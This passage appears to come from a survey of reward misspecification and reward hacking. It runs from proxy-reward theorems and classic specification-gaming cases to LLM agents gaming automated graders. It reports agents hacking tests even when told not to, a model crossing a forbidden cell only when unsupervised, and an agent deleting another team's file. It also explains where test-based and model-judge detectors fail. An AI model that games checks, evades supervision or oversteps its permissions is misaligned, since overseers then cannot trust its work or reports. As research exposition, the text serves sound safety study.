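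- evaluated quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- unevaluated quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the quality's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the agent shifts from acting on the designer's real goal to acting on the score.

If every w and r in the battery example is 1, the robot splits its time evenly at λ = 0 and spends no time on care at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, care has half the weight of the other jobs, so the best split under those weights is 4 hours for each of the other two jobs and 1 hour for care. This gives a true value of 5.00, less than 4% below the best. Giving the real goal some weight therefore prevents most of the loss, because the first hour of care adds so much value.

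This may explain why incomplete incentives often work tolerably well for people, who usually have their own reasons to do a job properly. A robot whose training began with random numbers has no such reasons, so its λ is close to 1. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents complied with a constraint in only 4.7% of runs when their instructions omitted it, which counts against the claim that language models behave as if λ were low because they already know what people mean.

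Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation misses at least one quality, the agent's work is worth less than the best that the same effort could achieve. They accept that this shortfall shrinks when unevaluated qualities improve along with evaluated ones. Their result is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because work can fall short of the best and still be far better than no work.

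They go on to argue that the problem grows as agents receive more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, and a fraction α of the pairs interacting, there are at least

N = T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities. If a fifth of the pairs interact and the evaluators manage one check per tool, they cover at most 10 of 19 qualities for ten tools, 100 of 1,090 for a hundred, and 1,000 of 100,900 for a thousand. Coverage falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

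The growth in N is an assumption, though a plausible one. Counting qualities also ignores how much each one matters. A thousand trivial interactions between tools could matter less than one check on whether the agent deleted the user's files. Wang and Huang also claim that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, but their first theorem shows only that some distortion exists at any given level of coverage.

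They consider the objection that one overall judgement of the finished work could cover everything, and reply that a single number can guide the agent in only one direction. But true value in their model is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly among the work's qualities. The hard part is therefore finding an evaluator who can notice all those qualities and weigh them correctly, not the use of a single score.

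### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might still hope for a proxy that is incomplete but safe, in the sense that improving it never makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues define this exactly. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

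J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function is unhackable relative to the true one if the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The proxy may still give two policies the same score when one is truly better.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. To raise its proxy reward, the robot must clean more of the attic and bedroom than before, and it can lose at most the 1 for the kitchen, so its true reward cannot fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which has a higher true reward.

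The proxy stops being safe if the house gains a cellar that is also worth 1 and also missing from the proxy. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen and cellar, though it is worth half as much. In this example, an omission is safe only while all the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single listed room. Each new omission makes that condition harder to meet.

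Allowing policies to act randomly can also make the proxy rank a worse policy above a better one, even with three rooms. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. The reward functions are the same as before, and only the set of available policies has grown.

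Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies contains an open set, roughly one in which the learner can adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction, then two reward functions are unhackable only in two cases:

- One of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return.
- They rank all the policies in exactly the same order.

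The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum. It adds up how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted and each count multiplied by its reward. Two such sums with different weights generally increase in different directions, so an open set of policies has room for a small step that raises one and lowers the other, as when the cleaning robot gave up a tenth of the attic for the whole kitchen. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, since those policies also contain an open set.

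For any finite set of policies, such as those that never choose at random, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies' counts not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a learned model of how the world works. On large sets of policies, nearly any error in such a model reverses the order of some pair of policies, even if the reward is perfect. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe model.

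These theorems give little indication of how much harm to expect. One misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the learner is to find it. The definition also counts cases in which a very good policy happens to score badly. Skalse and colleagues give the unrealistic example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In practice, a designer with an incomplete proxy cannot rely on it alone for safety, and has to limit the policies or the optimisation as well.

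### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

Some goals defeat the designer even when nothing is missing from the list. Suppose that the robot passes through two corridors, one after the other. The household does not mind which side it uses, as long as it keeps left in both or right in both, so that people know where to expect it. The reward at each step may depend only on the current corridor and the robot's choice there. Call the rewards aₗ and aᵣ for left and right in the first corridor, and bₗ and bᵣ in the second. The four policies have these returns:

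| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Left, left | aₗ + γbₗ |
| Right, right | aᵣ + γbᵣ |
| Left, right | aₗ + γbᵣ |
| Right, left | aᵣ + γbₗ |

The returns of the two consistent policies add up to aₗ + aᵣ + γ(bₗ + bᵣ), and so do the returns of the two mixtures. If both consistent policies scored higher than both mixtures, the consistent policies' sum would be larger. The sums are equal, so no choice of rewards expresses the goal.

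The result also holds when the robot's choice affects where it goes next. If a policy is not the best in every situation, changing its action in one situation can produce a policy that is at least as good everywhere. Changing "always left" in one corridor gives a mixture, so "always left" can be better than the mixtures only if it is the best in both corridors. The same applies to "always right". But if both policies are the best in both corridors, left and right are equally good in each, and the mixtures are just as good.

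Abel and colleagues give a proof for the opposite task, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one place, and they list "always move the same direction" on a grid as another example. They also tested how common such goals are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and checking whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the goals that people have, so these shares do not carry over to real tasks.

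*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that a step-by-step reward exists exactly when a person's preferences over outcomes meet five conditions. One condition is that whatever has just happened may shrink the difference between two possible futures but may not reverse which one is better. The corridor goal breaks this condition, because keeping left in the second corridor is better after keeping left in the first but worse after keeping right.

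The remedy is to let the reward depend on the past. If the situation includes the side that the robot used in the first corridor, a reward of 1 for using the same side again expresses the goal perfectly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds an ordering of policies that ordinary step-by-step rewards cannot produce but reward machines can, because reward machines track what has happened so far. The designer then has to know which parts of the past matter, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

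Some goals cannot be expressed as a total reward even with memory. Another of the five conditions is that mixing two options with the same third possibility must not change which is better. Suppose the owner wants as many toys fetched as possible, provided that the robot breaks at most half an object a week on average. Fetching 5 toys a week with no breakages is acceptable, but fetching 10 with one breakage is not. If the robot stays in its cupboard every other week, the weekly averages become 2.5 toys with no breakages and 5 toys with half a breakage. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers the second option. No single total can reproduce that switch, so the designer has to state the limit separately from the reward.

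Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even when the situations and actions are the same. A designer who can write a correct reward for each of two houses may therefore be unable to write one for a robot that could be placed in either.

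## How optimisers exploit flaws in rewards and environments

A flaw in a score does harm only when a learner finds behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Dharna and colleagues divide this reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the score rewards the wrong thing, as when the foraging robot takes a peg out of the nest and earns a second reward for bringing it back. In the second, the score is sound but the environment allows a solution the designer did not intend. For example, if the tabletop slopes slightly, the robot can nudge the pegs so that they roll into the nest, without learning to carry them.

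A designer who has rewarded the wrong thing usually has to change the score, while one whose environment permits a shortcut usually has to close the shortcut. Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction between these problems is fuzzy, because the score and the environment together define the task.

### Where the cases come from

For years researchers told each other these stories at conferences but rarely published them. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered 32 of them from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, is a sequel with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new.

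Neither collection can show how often learners exploit their scores. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the stories describe solutions that were better than anyone expected rather than failures. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might be unsafe. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so 26 cases could come from a few hundred experiments or from millions. The collections also leave out exploits that nobody noticed, which biases them in the other direction.

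The stories are better evidence of how such failures work, particularly when different algorithms produce the same failure. In the 1990s the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that walked fast, scoring them by the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. The centre of mass of a uniform tower ten metres high is five metres up, so it moves about five metres sideways when the tower topples. It moves further in a taller tower. A longer trial would have weakened the exploit, because a walker would have kept moving after the tower had fallen. Dharna and colleagues report that reinforcement learning later produced very similar bodies in another simulator.

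### Scores that reward the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers used these points as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean a well-run race.

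In a boat-racing game, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. Because circling earned more reward than racing, more training would not have sent the boat back to the race.

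DeepMind (2020) treats the points in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as the reward for riding towards the goal did for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. Replacing the points with a reward for finishing and a potential based on the boat's position along the course would have avoided this.

The layout of the course mattered as much as the score. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. Inspecting the reward function alone would not have revealed the problem.

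OpenAI proposed several remedies but did not report trying any of them on this game. The program could imitate human players, receive human feedback on its races, or infer the goal from many similar games. OpenAI pointed out that the last approach is risky, because an agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving it is also harmless where the consequences are much more serious.

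A reward for progress caused similar trouble in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learned agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted program controls the other. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) reports that the agents share a reward for the damage they do to enemy units, with 10 extra points for each kill and 200 for killing them all. The environment then scales these numbers down.

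The agents learned to leave enemy units with regrowing shields alive, let the shields recover and attack them again. Suppose the last enemy has a shield of 50 points and hardly any health. Killing it earns 210 points in bonuses. Wearing down the regrown shield five times earns 250, and the agents can still collect the 210 afterwards if there is time. The designers had used damage to measure progress towards victory, which fails when the enemy can recover from the damage. They patched the exploit after seeing it.

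### Judges who see too little

Sometimes the designer knows what counts as success but cannot observe it well enough. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in which a robot hand came closer to grasping an object. The system inferred a reward from their choices and trained the robot on it. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding the object.

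A single camera gives little information about distance. A hand anywhere along the line of sight to an object can seem to touch it, and moving there is much easier than grasping it. The people giving rewards rewarded both equally because they looked the same on the screen. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A second camera at another angle might also have worked, though it would have had its own blind spots.

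Automatic judges have blind spots too. CycleGAN is a pair of systems that learn to convert images from one style to another and back. In one experiment, it had to turn aerial photographs into maps, then turn the maps back into the original photographs. One part of the score measured how well the final image matched the original, and another came from a neural network that judged whether the map looked like a real one.

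The system learned to hide detail from the photograph in the map, as a pattern too faint for people to notice, and used it to reconstruct the photograph. A perfect reconstruction should have been impossible, because a map contains far less detail than a photograph. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph although the map showed only plain grey there. The researchers had assumed that a picture that looked like a map would contain only the information a map normally does.

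A test also misleads if the learner behaves differently during the test. In a 2001 experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers wanted to block any mutation that made copying faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the population rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, so the test no longer measured how fast they copied elsewhere.

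### Environments that allow another route

The StarCraft agents also found a way to win without learning to fight. In experiments without the extra reward for damage, the agents' results improved, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The simulator then handed the units to StarCraft's built-in program, which was a fairly good player.

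Winning was the right thing to reward, but the designers had assumed that the agents would stay in control throughout the battle. They changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. If they had penalised the agents for the takeover instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as exploiting a faulty reward. Whether an exploit is classed as a flaw in the reward or in the environment therefore depends on which one the designer chooses to fix. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the designers changed both, adding walls and a penalty for leaving the playing area.

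Closing the boundary works whatever the winning rates are, but a penalty for leaving the area works only if it is large enough. Suppose that a win is worth 1, the built-in program wins 60% of its battles, and the half-trained agents win 10%. With a penalty of 0.2, leaving is still worth 0.4 and staying only 0.1. The penalty must exceed 0.5 to make staying better, and the designer does not know either winning rate in advance.

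A simulator can contain exploitable errors that nobody wrote into it. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate part of the video game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. One network compressed each picture into a short code, and another predicted how the code would change. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, which avoids the computation needed to run the real game.

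The controller scored well, but in some trials the simulated monsters never fired because it had learned to move in ways that kept fireballs from appearing. It could even extinguish fireballs as they formed. This policy fails in the real game, where movement can't prevent or extinguish fireballs. The researchers had given the controller access to the internal state of the network that predicted the game, which they compared to letting a player see the game engine's memory. This access made it easier to find movements that pushed the simulator into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were wrong. The case illustrates the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, since even a correct score was of little use when it was based on false predictions.

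An optimiser working on real hardware can use the surrounding room as part of its solution. In 2002 Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on a board with transistors and programmable switches. They left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the rhythm, to see whether evolution would find another solution. The fitness function rewarded a frequency of 25 kHz and a steady rhythm. It also rewarded any measurable output, even noise, to avoid the bootstrap problem.

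One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Evolution had built a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. It still scored well because the test sampled the output for just 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and some of the radio signals were steady for that long.

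Dharna and colleagues classify the radio as a failure of the environment, because the experimenters had not expected the laboratory to affect the result. Bird and Layzell also blamed the score, which rewarded circuits for amplifying a signal even when it was noise. Sampling for longer would have fixed the score. Shielding the board would have fixed the environment by blocking radio waves, but it would not have kept out other influences, such as changes in temperature. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution might exploit any physical property that affects a circuit.

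The same openness is more worrying when the optimiser controls expensive or dangerous machinery. Researchers used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor and kept the plasma, the hot gas inside, stable for two seconds. The controller did this partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists running the reactor asked the team not to do it again. Nobody had thought to forbid it because no engineer would have used those coils that way. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it still kept the plasma stable.

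### Whether better optimisers help

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether exploits come from weak learners that cannot find the intended solution. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, nine proxies in all. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies and then measured the true reward.

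| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as the network grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
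| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

The clearest of these failures happened where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars join the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

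Keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed, which is the proxy, even though its driver never reaches their destination. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all eleven travel at 22 metres per second, the average speed is 22. If it stays where it is, the other ten can travel at 25, and the average across all eleven is 250/11, or about 22.7.

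Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for a sudden change in behaviour as network size increases. Up to a certain size, larger networks show no alarming behaviour. Beyond it, the network behaves in a qualitatively different way, and the proxy reward jumps while the true reward drops. Results from smaller networks are therefore of little use for predicting how a larger one will behave.

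Other experiments made the learners more capable in different ways. More precise control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection gave the epidemic controller better information, but the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell, so a proxy that looks safe under one kind of improvement may fail under another.

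These results do not show that more capable learners usually do worse. The researchers wrote flawed proxies on purpose, so we can infer little from five failures out of nine about the rewards that designers write for real use. Two of the five also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic task, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both the use of intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would call that a success, but it counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a reason.

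In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. An emergency visit was valued at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger networks gave so much more insulin that the total cost still rose. A patient who could afford the extra insulin might well prefer the larger networks' treatment for its lower health risk.

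Early checks would not have caught most of the failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 trials, once when less than 1% of training was complete and again at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive both times, even for networks that ended up exploiting the proxy. However, the proxy and true reward pairs with the strongest correlations showed no reward hacking.

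The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had already judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, though some reached almost 90% on others.

In NetHack, a stronger method found an exploit that weaker ones had missed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's judgements about what looked like progress to create an extra reward for exploring the game. They tested the agent on finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed to reach her, but the new agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts.

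The researchers watched the games and found that the agent never left the first level. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which in NetHack causes hallucinations. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at every step. Sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success recorded a win. If the chance of this were 1 in 400 at each step, the probability of a win within 200 steps beside a monster would be 1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰, or about 39%.

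The success check identified creatures by their picture on the screen, which is normally reliable. A check that read the creature's identity from the game's internal records would not have made this mistake. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that better exploration led their agent to rarer parts of the game, which is plausible but untested. The case at least shows that an environment may contain exploits that many earlier experiments did not reveal.

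OpenAI researchers trained a neural network to imitate people playing the building game Minecraft in a huge collection of online videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward function checked whether useful items had appeared in the player's inventory, starting with simple ones such as a crafting table, which a player needs to make better tools.

A glitch made this check unreliable. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, an unusable version of the item appears in the inventory without the player having made it. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, and then had no real table on which to make a wooden pickaxe. The researchers think this is the main reason it failed to learn even the early steps towards making the pickaxe.

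They then started from a version of the network that had also imitated people playing the first few minutes of the game, when players constantly make tables and simple tools. This version did not settle on the phantom table. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent that can already reach the later items often enough will give up the phantom table even if it finds the glitch, because the shortcut lowers its total reward.

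Suppose the table is worth 1 and the items it makes possible are worth another 10. The phantom table earns 1 at once. An agent that tries to make a real table succeeds half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5, and its overall probability q of obtaining the later items adds 10q. Trying to make a real table is therefore better when q exceeds 5%. For an agent that has almost never made a pickaxe, q is below 5%, so it needs practice or good examples before the larger rewards can influence it.

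Competence helps in Minecraft because the phantom table keeps the agent from earning later rewards. In CoastRunners, however, circling in the lagoon earns more points than finishing the race, so a better learner would only circle more efficiently.

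## Automatic grading of language-model agents

The Minecraft agent gave up the phantom table once it could do much of the task properly. Language models start with far more general competence, but their tasks are also much broader than a video game. Developers cannot watch every attempt, so a program or another model usually determines whether the agent has succeeded.

### From a request to a score

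Suppose a company wants an agent to repair a billing program that charges some customers twice. To train a model on this task, developers write instructions and give the model tools to read files, edit them and run commands. They put a copy of the program in a workspace, a set of files on an isolated computer. They also need a grader, and the simplest is a set of tests, short programs that run the repaired software on sample orders and compare each bill with the correct one. If the tests are in the same workspace as the billing program, the agent may be able to change the tests too.

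*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), shows how this fits the usual reinforcement-learning loop. The situation is all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the model finishes and the grader gives a single score, and developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens may therefore learn from one number, much like the foraging robot whose fitness was the final count of pegs.

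Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the dominant algorithms, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the choices in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73, regardless of how it earned its score, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four receive the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

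Tests suit tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and programming. For other qualities, such as clear writing, developers often train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It typically assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers can also skip this training and ask a language model to judge the work, often with a rubric, a written list of what good work should contain.

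A learned score can reward a feature that nobody meant to encourage. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that did not. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those models' answers to train later models, which learned to do the same.

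### When wrong work passes

A test of the billing program can cover only some of the possible orders. An agent could make the program handle those orders correctly and leave the fault in place for all the others. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that such loopholes matter in evaluations as well as in training, because a model may have learned to exploit them before it is evaluated.

Even when a goal is defined mathematically, the program that checks it can accept answers that don't meet the definition. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner ran into this in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs written by a language model. In one problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Their checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve placed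 many of the corners in almost the same spot.

The checker could not distinguish such corners. If two points are 10⁻¹⁰ apart, their distances from any third point differ by at most 10⁻¹⁰, so a checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ treats those distances as equal. Exact arithmetic removes this loophole, but someone first has to realise that the tolerance matters.

Software tasks give agents many more ways to exploit a grader. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* examines GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make existing programs run faster. Its detector prompts GPT-5 several times to determine whether a solution is a hack and takes the majority verdict. On average, it classified 30% of the models' solutions as hacks. The benchmark's correctness tests caught many of them, but not all.

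Repeating the question helps only if the judge's errors vary. If each verdict were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But all five verdicts come from the same model, so a solution that misleads it once may well mislead it every time. Hundreds of the detected hacks were also checked by hand, which can reveal solutions wrongly flagged as hacks but not hacks that the detector missed.

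*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching hacks by giving agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. It tested a model as judge, extra tests hidden from the agents, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. An agent can also fail a hidden test through an honest mistake, so a failure does not prove that it cheated.

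### When right work fails

A grader can also be too strict. Suppose one billing test requires a function called "merge_orders", but the instructions never mention that name. An agent that repairs the program perfectly but gives the function another name will fail the test.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, in February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found flawed tests in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 26 they checked for features that the problem description did not specify. The remaining seven had other faults.

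OpenAI audited only problems that models struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But those 82 problems alone are about 16% of it, enough to outweigh a difference of a few points between two leading models. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a test for an unstated detail, while a model that programs better but doesn't remember the solution fails.

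In training, an overly strict grader makes cheating more attractive. Suppose an agent's honest repairs are correct 40% of the time and a shortcut passes the tests 30% of the time. With sound tests, honest work earns more reward. If the tests reject half of all correct repairs, honest work passes only 20% of the time and the shortcut becomes the better policy.

If a task is impossible to pass honestly, only attempts that cheat can succeed. When three honest attempts score 0 and one cheating attempt scores 1, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would give an honest attempt that was the only one of four to solve a hard task. If all four attempts pass an easy task, one of them by cheating, every advantage is zero. Training on impossible tasks may therefore teach more cheating than training on easy tasks with the same loophole.

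Models often cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four leading models on 24 versions of a simple sorting task, which varied the difficulty, the threats in the prompt and whether the instructions prohibited hacking. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the evaluation to pass its tests, sometimes despite an explicit prohibition, and often acknowledged that this was dishonest. The experiment did not train the models further, so it does not show how much impossible tasks in their earlier training had contributed to this behaviour.

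### A small world with a hidden score

Such habits are hard to study in commercial models because outsiders cannot see or repeat their training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) therefore adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of tiny puzzles, for language models. The model sees a grid of text symbols and moves one cell at a time. In five of the nine puzzles, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that represents what the designers wanted.

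They first tested four models without further training, over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps each. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but not the objective. Omitting the objective avoided giving away the answer, but some failures may therefore reflect confusion about the task.

In one puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. In the original design a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and crossing the cell then costs 30 points. When the supervisor is absent, crossing costs nothing in the observed reward but still costs 30 in the hidden one. With a best possible score of about 40, and ignoring the few extra steps of the longer path, three simple policies would score as follows:

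| Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never crosses the cell | 40 | 40 |
| Crosses only when unsupervised | 40 | 25 |
| Always crosses | 25 | 10 |

GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one, close to the scores in the last row. The other three models also crossed the cell whether or not the supervisor was there.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both rewards. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden reward, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 and 25. These figures match the last two rows of the table. The larger model seems to have learned to avoid the forbidden cell only when the supervisor was present, which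 is what the observed reward favours.

Another puzzle, Boat Race, simplifies the problem in CoastRunners. The agent earns points for entering arrow cells in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. The two larger Qwen2.5 models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow and ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

The paper attributes both results to poor exploration: the models settled on an early source of reward and never found the safe policy. More detailed feedback on individual steps did not help, nor did a longer memory of past moves or a prompt that encouraged exploration. Rewarding the models for choosing more randomly either had no effect or made them produce nonsense.

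The paper's figures suggest a simpler explanation. A different model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the puzzle and earned an observed reward of 24, barely more than the 22 for going back and forth. Training would therefore barely favour the laps even if the learner discovered them. In Absent Supervisor, the safe path is slightly longer, so it scores slightly worse when nobody is watching. Better exploration cannot fix either case, because the score ranks the intended behaviour about level with the exploit or below it.

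Poor exploration better explains the failures in Island Navigation, a puzzle in which the observed reward was correct. Smaller models mistook water for the goal and learned to walk into it. This ended the episode early and lost fewer points than wandering, so training reinforced the mistake. The largest model learned to reach the real goal in one run, but the result did not hold across runs.

The hidden reward can also be misleading. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41, about the best possible. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown cell for an object to collect, so it walked straight into the cell and the grader recorded this as safe behaviour.

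### How much do current models cheat?

An evaluator who finds cheating has to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 25 and passes 35 by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 62% (40 out of 65) if the runs with cheating are excluded.

The way cheating is counted affects the results of METR, a research organisation that measures the "time horizon" of AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust. In the example above, the agent would be above the 50% mark under two of the three counts and below it under the third.

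Rates of cheating also depend on the definition. The UK's AI Security Institute counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that an agent takes to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes attempted to cheat. The rate was 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

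Later in 2026 the security company Gray Swan compared 20 models on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The test counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, along with reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

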